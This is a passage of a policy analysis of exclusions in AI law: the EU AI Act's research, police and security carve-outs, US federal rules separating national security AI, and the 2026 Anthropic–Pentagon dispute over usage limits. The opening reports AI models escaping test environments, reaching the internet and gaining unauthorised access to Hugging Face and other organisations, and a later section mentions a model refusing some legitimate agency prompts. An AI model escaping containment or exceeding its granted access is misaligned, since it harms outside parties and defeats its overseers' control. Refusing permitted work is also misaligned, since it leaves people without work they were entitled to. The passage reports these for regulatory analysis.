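The research exclusions came into dispute in 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes a first round of questions to developers whom the Commission did not name. In October Euronews reported that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the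 Commission used its first requests to ask leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these events. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an account of the Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped during development.

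Under the EU AI Act, a company puts a system into service by supplying it for its intended purpose, and losing control of an agent is not supplying it. That definition counts against the Commission, and the exception for real-world testing doesn't help the Commission much, because it seems to cover only developers who chose to test outside the laboratory.

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different reading. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" once an escaped model has an impact on the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is sensible as policy, since the people harmed are outside the experiment and never agreed to it. But the Act's text gives it weak support, because an effect on the market does not trigger the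 Act under Article 2. The closest support is the Commission's existing view that some internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market when that use affects the rights of people in the Union, though extending this view from use to accidents is a considerable step.

A better argument is that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which does not require the escape to count as a release. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter made this point to Bloomberg. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes loss of control and cyber offence among those risks. The code of practice for these providers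 extends the assessment to the "entire model lifecycle", including development before a model reaches the market. On this view, a company that sells a model in the EU can breach its duties by failing to assess risks during internal research.

A code of practice can't override Article 2(8), which says the whole regulation does not apply to activity before release. The Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect. The Commission would also need to connect the model under test to one that the company had already marketed or later put on the market, which would be hardest for a model that never leaves the company.

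In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes testing a model from using it inside the company, for instance for legal tasks or to design the next model. He considers that research and testing before internal deployment arguably fall outside the Act. Internal deployment falls within it, he argues, because "putting into service" includes a provider's own use, unless the company developed and deployed the system solely for scientific research.

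If using a model to build its successor counts as scientific research, a company could keep a very consequential use of AI outside the Act for as long as it kept the model to itself. Recital 25 suggests that the research exception would not cover a model the company also means to sell, because the company did not develop that model solely for research. The Act is also harder to apply where the staff and servers are in California, because the definition of putting into service covers a provider's own use only "in the Union", although Pistillo also considers arguments based on output used in the Union. He accepts that the question is open. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids it by naming internal use among the catastrophic risks that large developers must assess.

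In the cost model, a developer that stays in the research channel forgoes revenue from customers who can't yet buy its AI model. This qualifying cost is normally high, but it falls as the AI model becomes more useful to its own maker. Some delay is also ordinary. GPT-4, for example, spent six months inside OpenAI before its public release. Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic labelled work as research, or held a model back, to avoid the Act.

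As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open them that month or in January, and that fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Whatever the Commission decides, the research exclusions do not override computer crime law. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's hacking statute over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

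### Biometric bans and their police exceptions

The Act does not exempt police in general, but several of its bans have exceptions for them. The ban on live facial recognition in public places has three. Police may use the technology to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to find a suspect in a listed serious crime.

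None of these is available until the member state has passed a law that allows it. The police must then complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data and results. They must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

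Governments' operational argument is strongest for live facial recognition. In a kidnapping the first hours matter most, and an absolute ban would stop police from searching station cameras even if a judge thought the search justified. EDRi and ECNL campaigned for a ban without exceptions. They object partly on practical grounds, because a city that wants to use live recognition twice a year has to install the cameras, software and watchlists permanently, and after that only procedural rules prevent routine use.

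Police can also avoid the ban on real-time identification by waiting, because the Act treats searches of recorded footage as high-risk but does not ban them. Article 26 requires authorisation within 48 hours when police search recordings for a particular suspect, but requires none when they make a first identification from facts directly linked to the crime. The definition of "real-time" includes short delays, expressly to prevent circumvention, so holding the images for a minute would not avoid the ban, but holding them overnight probably would. A night's delay would be too long in a kidnapping but would matter little if police wanted a list of who attended a protest.

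The Act's ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, so a border authority may use such a system in an interview, though the Act treats that use as high-risk. The ban on sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired image sets and some police categorisation. The Act also normally requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

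The newest ban also has a police exception. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a right to do so. The European Parliament and Council cite the examples of authorities investigating crime and testers checking whether a system complies. This exception is easy to defend because investigators and testers cannot do their work without handling the material.

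### Emergency use before assessment

Before a high-risk system enters service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's technical requirements. Article 46 lets a national regulator authorise a system for a limited period before that assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without authorisation, but must request it during or after use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

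The Article 46 exception differs from an exclusion because the regulator may approve only a system that it concludes meets the technical requirements. The regulator must also tell the Commission and the other member states, though it can leave out sensitive operational data. The exception is weak on timing because it requires the request for approval "without undue delay" but, unlike the facial recognition rules, sets no limit in hours. Discarding an output also doesn't undo an arrest it led to.

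For most listed policing uses, police would gain little from skipping the assessment under Article 46, because the provider assesses its own system and no outside body takes part. They would gain more with some biometric systems, which need an outside assessment. The derogation would be a poor route for an agency that wanted to avoid scrutiny in general, because using it means writing to a regulator.

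### The non-public register

Providers of most listed high-risk systems must register them in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use. Much of the database is public, but under Article 49(4), entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, only the Commission and designated national authorities can access that section. These authorities must be data protection authorities or bodies that meet similar conditions of independence.

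Governments again argue for secrecy, saying that a public list would help traffickers. EDRi and ECNL replied that journalists, lawyers and the people a system affects can't challenge it unless they know it exists. *Automating authority*, a report on AI in policing and border control by the civil liberties group Statewatch, similarly objects that the EU is building infrastructure for "security AI" out of public view.

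Entries in the closed section are also shorter, which secrecy from the public does not explain. They omit the description of the data a system uses and how it works, its certificates, its declaration of conformity and its instructions for use. Police and migration authorities that register a use also leave out the summaries of their impact assessments. The need to hide this information from suspects is no reason to hide it from the regulator cleared to read the section. A government could reply that a central database could attract hackers and that regulators can request the documents separately. This is a reasonable argument for omitting detailed instructions, but a weaker one for omitting a one-page summary of an assessment of people's rights. A regulator also has to suspect something before requesting the documents.

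A provider may decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk duties, but it must still register the system. If it registers in the closed section, it also does not have to name the condition it relied on. The Digital Omnibus has since removed the summary of the provider's grounds from registration in every sector, although the provider must keep its written assessment and national authorities can ask for it.

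Even so, the non-public register gives an inspector the tool's name, maker and purpose, which the security exclusion does not.

### Who asked for the exceptions

The policing exceptions came mainly from national governments. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live facial recognition in public places, with no exceptions for police. The Council had already proposed several exceptions, and the final text is much closer to its version.

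In January 2025, Investigate Europe, a cross-border team of journalists, reported on records of the member states' closed negotiations. It found that France, backed by other governments, had led a push to keep national security outside the Act and to give police and border authorities more room to use biometric surveillance and emotion recognition. These governments went further than choosing between existing legal channels, because they helped write lighter rules for the systems their own agencies would use. The public learned the details of their positions only after the law had passed.

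The records are good evidence of what governments asked for, but they don't show that the operational reasons were insincere. Interior ministries would presumably have made the same requests if they had fully believed those reasons. Such lobbying is also ordinary in the Council, where governments are legislators. A better criticism is that most of the negotiation took place where outsiders could not test the reasons.

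### How later dates change the choice

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for policing and migration by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Neither reason is specific to security, and the delay also covers recruitment and education.

For police, the delay widens the gap between the rules for live and retrospective facial recognition. The ban on live use already applies, but the authorisation rule for searching recordings is postponed until December 2027. Until then, police who search old footage must follow data protection law and national procedure, but they need no separate approval under the AI Act. The delay also makes the security exclusion less useful for systems that the Act permits, since few duties apply to them in the meantime, but it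 doesn't change the exclusion's usefulness for banned systems.

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market or in service when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that once a provider has lawfully supplied one unit, it can keep selling the same model without new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A supplier that delivers one copy of its tool to a police force in November 2027 can therefore sell the same tool to other forces for more than two and a half years without meeting the new obligations. It also has a reason to avoid significant design changes during that time, even if they would make the tool more accurate.

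The longest compliance period applies to the EU's large databases on travellers, visa applicants, asylum seekers and wanted people, such as the Schengen Information System and Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints. Under Article 111(1), AI components put into service in these databases before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. Border posts depend on the databases every day, so there is a case for changing them slowly. But many of the people recorded in them are foreigners with little practical means of contesting an error, and digital rights groups objected that the Act would protect them last.

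The Omnibus moved the general date but left the cut-off for the special rule unchanged, so an AI component that enters service later can have an earlier deadline. A component that enters service in July 2027 has until the end of 2030 to comply, while one that enters service in October 2027 falls under the general rule and has until August 2030. An agency therefore gets more time to comply by launching early, even though the standards meant to guide the component's design may not be ready.

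## How US federal rules separate national security AI from other government AI

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's. White House memoranda set most of the rules for the federal government's own use of AI. They classify a tool mainly by the computer system it runs in, and if that system is a "national security system", the ordinary rules do not apply to the tool.

The category "national security system" comes from cybersecurity law, where it helps determine who sets the security standards for government computers. The White House now also uses it to decide whether an agency must assess an AI tool's effects on the public. These questions differ because a network can need strong protection from foreign hackers even if the AI running on it makes decisions about ordinary people.

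### What counts as a national security system

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security, at 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), cover information systems that an agency uses or operates, directly or through a contractor or another organisation. A system qualifies if at least one of these statements is true:

1. Its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities.
2. Its function, operation or use involves cryptologic activities related to national security, such as code-breaking.
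3. Its function, operation or use involves command and control of military forces.
4. Its function, operation or use involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system.
5. Its function, operation or use is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.
6. Procedures for classified information protect it at all times, under criteria in an executive order or an Act of Congress for keeping information secret in the interest of national defence or foreign policy.

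Under the statute, a system for "routine administrative and business applications" such as payroll, finance, logistics or personnel management does not count as mission-critical. But this exclusion applies only to the mission-critical ground, so a payroll system that is always protected by procedures for classified information is still a national security system. An intelligence service could also argue that a personnel database of its undercover officers involves intelligence activities.

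Under the exclusion, software that ranks applicants for clerical jobs at the Pentagon is a personnel application, so the armed forces' need for staff is not enough to make it a national security system. The EU Act leaves open whether that need would be enough to exempt such software.

The US definition is far looser for systems with mixed uses than the EU's exclusive-purpose test, under which a system with even one policing purpose loses the exemption. Under the US statute, the main test is whether a system's use "involves" a security activity, and the system may have other uses too. On a literal reading, one intelligence use can take a whole system out of the ordinary rules.

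### How the ordinary rules sort an AI tool

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets out the ordinary rules. This memorandum, usually called M-25-21, is by Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies spend money and manage themselves. An official who applies the memorandum has to answer five questions.

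1. Does the memorandum cover the activity? It leaves out basic and applied research, unless the purpose is to develop a particular application for an agency. It also leaves out government-owned laboratories that contractors operate, including those that do defence research.
2. Is the AI a component of a national security system? If it is, the whole memorandum falls away.
3. Does the tool belong to an element of the Intelligence Community, the agencies and offices that US law designates for intelligence work? If so, the duties on high-impact AI and public inventories do not apply, even to a tool that is not part of a national security system.
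4. Is the tool "high-impact"? It is if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, their safety or their access to public services. The memorandum presumes this for a list of uses, among them identifying criminal suspects, police monitoring of social media, and risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country.
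5. Does an exception apply? An agency's chief AI officer can certify a small, short pilot, which is then exempt from the minimum practices. The same officer can waive a practice for a particular tool after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

If no exception applies to a high-impact tool, the agency must test it before deployment and write an impact assessment that covers data quality and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. During use, the agency must monitor the tool, train its operators and maintain suitable human oversight. People affected by its decisions should get a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April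 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply.

M-25-21 doesn't require any of these practices for AI in a national security system. Some would make no sense there, since an agency can't invite a foreign spy to appeal against the algorithm that flagged him. But testing, data checks and internal review can be done without publicity, and they seem at least as useful for a tool that selects people for surveillance as for one that screens benefits applications. The secrecy argument therefore supports removing the duties to publish and to notify, but gives little support to removing the rest.

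### Who stays out of the public inventories

Most agencies must list their uses of AI every year, send the list to OMB and publish a version of it. The Department of Defense and the Intelligence Community are exempt. Both exemptions depend on who uses the tool, so they cover more than the definition of a national security system does.

The Pentagon's recruitment software, for example, is an ordinary system. M-25-21 presumes that software for screening job applicants is high-impact, so the Pentagon has to test and assess it. But the department need not list it, and an applicant would have trouble learning that it exists. The exemption for intelligence work also covers parts of civilian departments, because the Intelligence Community includes the intelligence elements of the FBI and of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

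Vought writes that "other policy" governs national security systems, and refers agencies to the Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI plan, its directive on autonomous weapons, and a set of ethics principles for intelligence agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed how the Pentagon was carrying out the 2022 plan. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that the auditors found 29 of the plan's 64 tasks unfinished in April 2026. That put completion at about 55 percent, compared with the department's target of 76 percent for the previous fiscal year. The coordinating office had filled three of its ten authorised posts and had no measure of whether the finished tasks were making AI more trustworthy. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible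 AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, adds that officials told the auditors that AI projects did not always closely follow the guidelines.

An unfinished plan weakens the assumption that a system exempt from the civilian rules is covered by similarly strong security rules. It does not prove that any particular system is unsafe, and weapons go through other tests.

### The 2024 rules inside the exempt channel

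National security systems had their own public AI rules for about nineteen months. President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, in October of that year. It directed agencies to adopt AI faster for security purposes while protecting human rights, civil liberties and privacy. It also made a civilian body, the AI Safety Institute, the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for government testing.

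The detailed rules were in a framework that the White House published with the memorandum. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the framework's main parts were prohibited uses, high-impact uses that needed additional scrutiny, and minimum practices for managing risk. Prohibited uses included tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, and letting AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status. Labelling a person a suspected terrorist counted as high-impact if the label could affect their liberty or their right to enter the country.

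The minimum practices resembled the civilian ones and included testing, risk assessment and human oversight. A chief AI officer could waive them in writing. Agencies also had to inventory their high-impact uses every year, but they reported the inventory only within the government.

An agency that moved a tool from an ordinary system into a national security system therefore avoided publication and public comment, but it still had to test the tool and comply with a list of bans. In the cost model, the framework made the exempt channel more burdensome and so reduced the gain from moving there. Its weakness was that it rested on presidential authority alone, so the next president could revoke it.

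### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set a new policy with four pillars.

- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available to security staff "without delay".
- Adaptation: agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can, build their own where security or the mission requires it, and share the results where possible.
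- Assurance: AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it. They must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can switch off a system that the armed forces depend on.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are answerable for compliance.

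The administration's case is mostly about speed. According to NSPM-11, earlier "undue bureaucracy" slowed adoption and left agencies dependent on single suppliers while competitors went ahead with little concern for civil liberties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites surging demand for AI inside the security agencies. Rocco also gave a favourable account in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group.

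The advantage of accountability through the chain of command is that everyone knows who decided on a strike, and the commander who answers for it can't blame the algorithm. But the same commander usually wants the mission to succeed quickly. M-25-21 requires an agency to find a reviewer who did not work on the tool, whereas NSPM-11 has no such requirement in its public text. NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance also adds no limits beyond existing law, while the 2024 framework named particular uses that an official could check a proposal against.

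NSPM-11 does provide for more detailed rules. It gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for these systems, 90 days to issue a governance policy with "implementation and reporting requirements". That policy "should maximize consistency" with M-25-21 and similar civilian rules, "to the extent appropriate", and the bodies that write it also judge what is appropriate. On a generous reading, they could apply nearly all the civilian practices except publication and appeals to national security systems, which would create a common floor in the sense used earlier, but on a narrow reading they could apply almost none.

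The timing also created a gap, because the White House withdrew the framework at once but allowed three months for its replacement. Agencies' internal policies presumably filled part of this gap, since under NSPM-11 agencies are to revise those policies only after the new guidance arrives.

A classified annex was due on the same timetable. The earlier NSM-25 also had a classified annex, but it accompanied a detailed public framework. Without such a framework, outsiders can't tell how many of the rules in use are secret.

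### What the deadlines produced

Four items were due by 3 September 2026: the governance policy, the classified annex, an update of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, and a plan for access to computing power. Seven more were due by 3 October:

- faster procurement processes
- partnerships to help companies protect their models
- exchanges of data and models between agencies
- a reserve of outside AI experts
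- a training curriculum
- a joint strategy for managing AI risk
- standard methods for testing and evaluation.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that any of the eleven is complete. This is weak evidence that agencies missed the deadlines, because the annex is secret by design and NSPM-11 does not order anyone to publish the governance policy. It mentions publishing the risk strategy and, "where appropriate", the testing methods, but only after White House officials review them. Finding no document does not show that none exists, which is also true of the civilian rules that Schwab and colleagues searched for.

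The evidence is slightly better for the weapons directive, because reporters and legislators were watching for an update. It was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain. No news of a revised text had emerged by early December.

### Directive 3000.09

Being integral to a weapon is one ground for giving equipment national security status, so M-25-21 rarely covers autonomous weapons. The main public rule on their autonomy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive in place since 2012. It requires testing and evaluation, and a way for humans to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

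The directive sets conditions but contains no ban. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of policy on emerging capabilities, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The January 2023 revision he was presenting also added a senior-level oversight group.

NSPM-11 orders an update of the directive, followed by yearly reviews, to keep it current with the technology. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked what would limit those risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. His concerns include friendly fire and the safety of civilians in countries that host US forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

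The directive also has a problem defining what counts as a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the definition covers only the drone, a developer could put the consequential decisions in software on a distant server and submit less for review. Tan agrees that the definitions need work but favours an update over a complete rewrite. Even inside the exempt channel, the label officials give a system affects how much scrutiny it gets.

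Congress has begun to put some of these rules into statute, where a presidential memorandum can't remove them. According to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, Section 1533 of the annual defence act creates a team to write assessment and oversight requirements for AI models that the Pentagon uses. The provision in the U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* is narrower and covers the reporting of waivers. The House and Senate disagree about how much further to go. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a House bill would direct the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues as the Senate's version but would leave it more discretion.

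Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a Pentagon memo of 30 November that sets out plans for a new headquarters for drone and robotic warfare, with initial operations by October 2027. Its organisers intend to ask Congress by the end of December for special authorities. If legislation does not come, they write, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation is a normal power and using it would not be improper in itself, but it means that the parts of the plan that existing authority can support may go ahead even if Congress refuses.

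### Whether NSPM-11 is continuity or change

Horowitz, formerly at the Pentagon and now at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11. In his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he points out that both administrations wanted humans to remain responsible for what military AI does. He also considers the weapons directive update sensible and says it was already on the way.

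Others saw the memorandum as a break with earlier policy. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes an order for a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) finds a decisive shift in priority from governance to adoption. EPIC is the most critical, writing that the memorandum "pays lip service" to rights while giving agencies little information on how to protect them.

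Much of the disagreement between Horowitz and EPIC arises because he compares principles while EPIC compares instructions. Horowitz is largely right about the principles. EPIC is also right about the public text, because NSPM-11 has no list of high-impact uses, no minimum practices for them and no procedure for waiving those practices. EPIC's criticism would be fairer if it took account of the governance policy that the memorandum orders, which could restore much of what the framework contained. But that policy was due three months ago, and until the public can read it, believing that the working rules will carry over means trusting this White House, and Horowitz himself doubts that it has earned that trust.

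EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties "of American citizens", since constitutional protections cover many noncitizens. The phrase can't take those protections away, and NSPM-11 refers to the Constitution elsewhere without that limit. But an analyst who reads the phrase literally may do less checking when a tool flags foreigners, whom border and counterterrorism tools flag most.

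Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wrote the other half of the article and is more favourable. In his view, the government can't build the leading models itself, so it is developing its own ways to test them. He says the approach under Biden relied on a civilian standards body and voluntary tests, while the new one brings testing in-house and makes it a term of the contract. This could produce stricter tests, because the government can refuse to buy, but it also leaves the government to judge whether it has tested enough. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law, and Horowitz wants it to keep paying close attention, so neither wants the executive to settle these questions alone.

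### The breadth of the "national security enterprise"

NSPM-11 applies to the "national security enterprise", which covers the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), the intelligence agencies and any other agency that builds or uses a national security system. It also includes agencies that "otherwise serve a national security role".

That group is much wider than the military and intelligence agencies. A civilian agency with one classified network qualifies because it uses a national security system. The final phrase adds agencies that have no such system. The memorandum does not define "a national security role", so almost any large department could probably make some claim to one. The Treasury enforces sanctions, the Department of Energy maintains nuclear weapons, and a health agency could point to its work on biological threats.

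The breadth of the enterprise has less legal effect than it might seem, because M-25-21 exempts AI in national security *systems*, and an agency's membership of the enterprise does not turn its ordinary software into one. The new governance policy is also supposed to cover only those systems. So a visa-processing tool at a member agency should still need an impact assessment.

The practical effects could be larger. Once the new guidance is out, every agency that performs a national security function must bring "all relevant policies" into line with NSPM-11, including its instruction to remove barriers to rapid deployment. An agency could apply that instruction to its civilian tools too. NSPM-11 also calls for agencies to share models and data across the enterprise. Sharing saves money and avoids duplicate work, but more tools will then serve both security and civilian missions, and the US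 definition works worst for those tools.

### One tool for immigration and counterterrorism

Suppose DHS buys the data-analysis tool from the earlier examples. Immigration officers want it to decide whom to detain, and intelligence analysts want it to look for terrorist plots. The FBI is considering the same tool for its investigations.

| Use | National security system? | High-impact duties in M-25-21 | Public inventory |
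|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration officers rank foreign nationals for detention | Normally no | Apply | Listed |
| FBI agents look for suspects in a criminal terrorism case | Arguable | Apply if the answer is no and the unit is outside the Intelligence Community | Listed on the same conditions |
| The intelligence office of DHS searches for foreign plots | Yes | Do not apply | Not listed |
| Immigration and intelligence staff share one platform | Probably yes, if DHS treats it as a single system | Probably do not apply to either use | Probably not listed |

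The FBI case is arguable because a terrorism investigation can be both police work and intelligence work. The statute sets no minimum for how much intelligence activity a system must involve, and only the bureau's intelligence elements belong to the Intelligence Community.

Whether M-25-21 covers the immigration use of the shared platform depends largely on where DHS draws the boundary of the "system". If DHS treats the platform as one national security system, the memorandum covers neither the immigration use nor the intelligence use. A lawyer for a detained person could reply that the memorandum excludes AI only "when it is being used as a component" of such a system, which suggests judging each use separately. That argument is strong if immigration officers run their own copy on an unclassified server, but weak if they log in to the shared platform, because the AI is then still a component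 of it. The officers might also receive only a list of names from the analysts, in which case they have no tool of their own to assess.

The agency that runs a system decides whether it is a national security system, and M-25-21 places very few requirements on that decision. If DHS concluded that its immigration tool was not high-impact, an official would have to give written reasons to the chief AI officer, who must provide them to OMB on request. If the chief AI officer waived a safeguard, DHS would have to tell OMB within 30 days. DHS would normally have to publish a summary in both cases. The memorandum has no equivalent requirements for a decision that the tool is part of a national security system, although that decision removes all the safeguards.

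Reclassifying the tool as a national security system would, however, be a heavy burden for an agency with thousands of immigration officers in the field. National security systems have to meet strict cybersecurity requirements, and a classified one would exclude officers without clearances. An intelligence office that already has the network and the cleared staff would have much less difficulty, so it is more likely that such an office would pass along a list of names.

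Under the 2024 framework, DHS would still have had to treat labelling suspected terrorists as a high-impact use, and it could not have let the tool make a final immigration decision. Unless the unpublished policy restores those limits, moving the tool under the national security rules now removes more safeguards than it did before the change in June 2026.

A person flagged by the tool can do little to change how it is classified. Neither M-25-21 nor NSPM-11 creates a right that the person could enforce in court. They can challenge their detention under immigration law or the Constitution, and may raise the tool's errors if they know about the tool and the government relied on those errors. OMB could question the classification, but the secretary of defence, the director of national intelligence and agency heads hold the main authority over these systems. No published case shows DHS or the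 FBI reclassifying an immigration tool to avoid M-25-21, though a successful attempt would leave little evidence.

### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't seem to contain a comparable exclusion for military or intelligence AI. Such an exclusion is less necessary because these laws regulate the companies that develop the most capable models, not the federal agencies that use them. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and the law lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect national security. The RAISE Act, which New York revised to resemble California's law, takes much the same approach. A developer that sells a model to both the public and the Pentagon therefore keeps its state duties for that model, even when M-25-21 doesn't cover the Pentagon's use of it.

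## How procurement and purchased data change which limits apply

State laws on frontier developers do not govern how the Pentagon uses a model, and the public federal rules set few specific limits on AI in national security systems. For a commercial model on a classified network, the most specific limit in force may therefore be the supplier's usage policy, under which the customer agrees not to use the product for certain purposes.

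A usage policy is a fragile limit because the two sides negotiate it in private and can drop it the same way. Someone harmed by a breach normally can't sue under the contract, since they aren't a party to it. Even so, two restrictions in one such policy led to a dispute in 2026 that reached a federal appeals court.

### What a supplier can enforce

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how limits worked in practice on Claude, an Anthropic model that US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The commercial version has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, separate safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and customers accept a usage policy.

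Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, had only some of this. Its monitoring gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitoring could not block anything. The usage policy was, in the court's words, "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model, so it would probably have learned of a breach only if someone in the government or at a contractor told the company.

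A limit trained into the model works without anyone having to report a breach, but it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Limits in a contract are easier to tailor to the customer than limits trained into a model.

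### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

By January 2026 Anthropic had loosened its terms for the Pentagon. Its policy for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Two prohibitions remained, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Despite them, the Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

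The conflict began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in emails that testing had not shown Claude to be safe for the two prohibited uses. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand beyond Anthropic by ordering the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

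Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of sensitive contracts. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the product as dangerous and the second treats it as indispensable.

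Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that "I think we are very close here."

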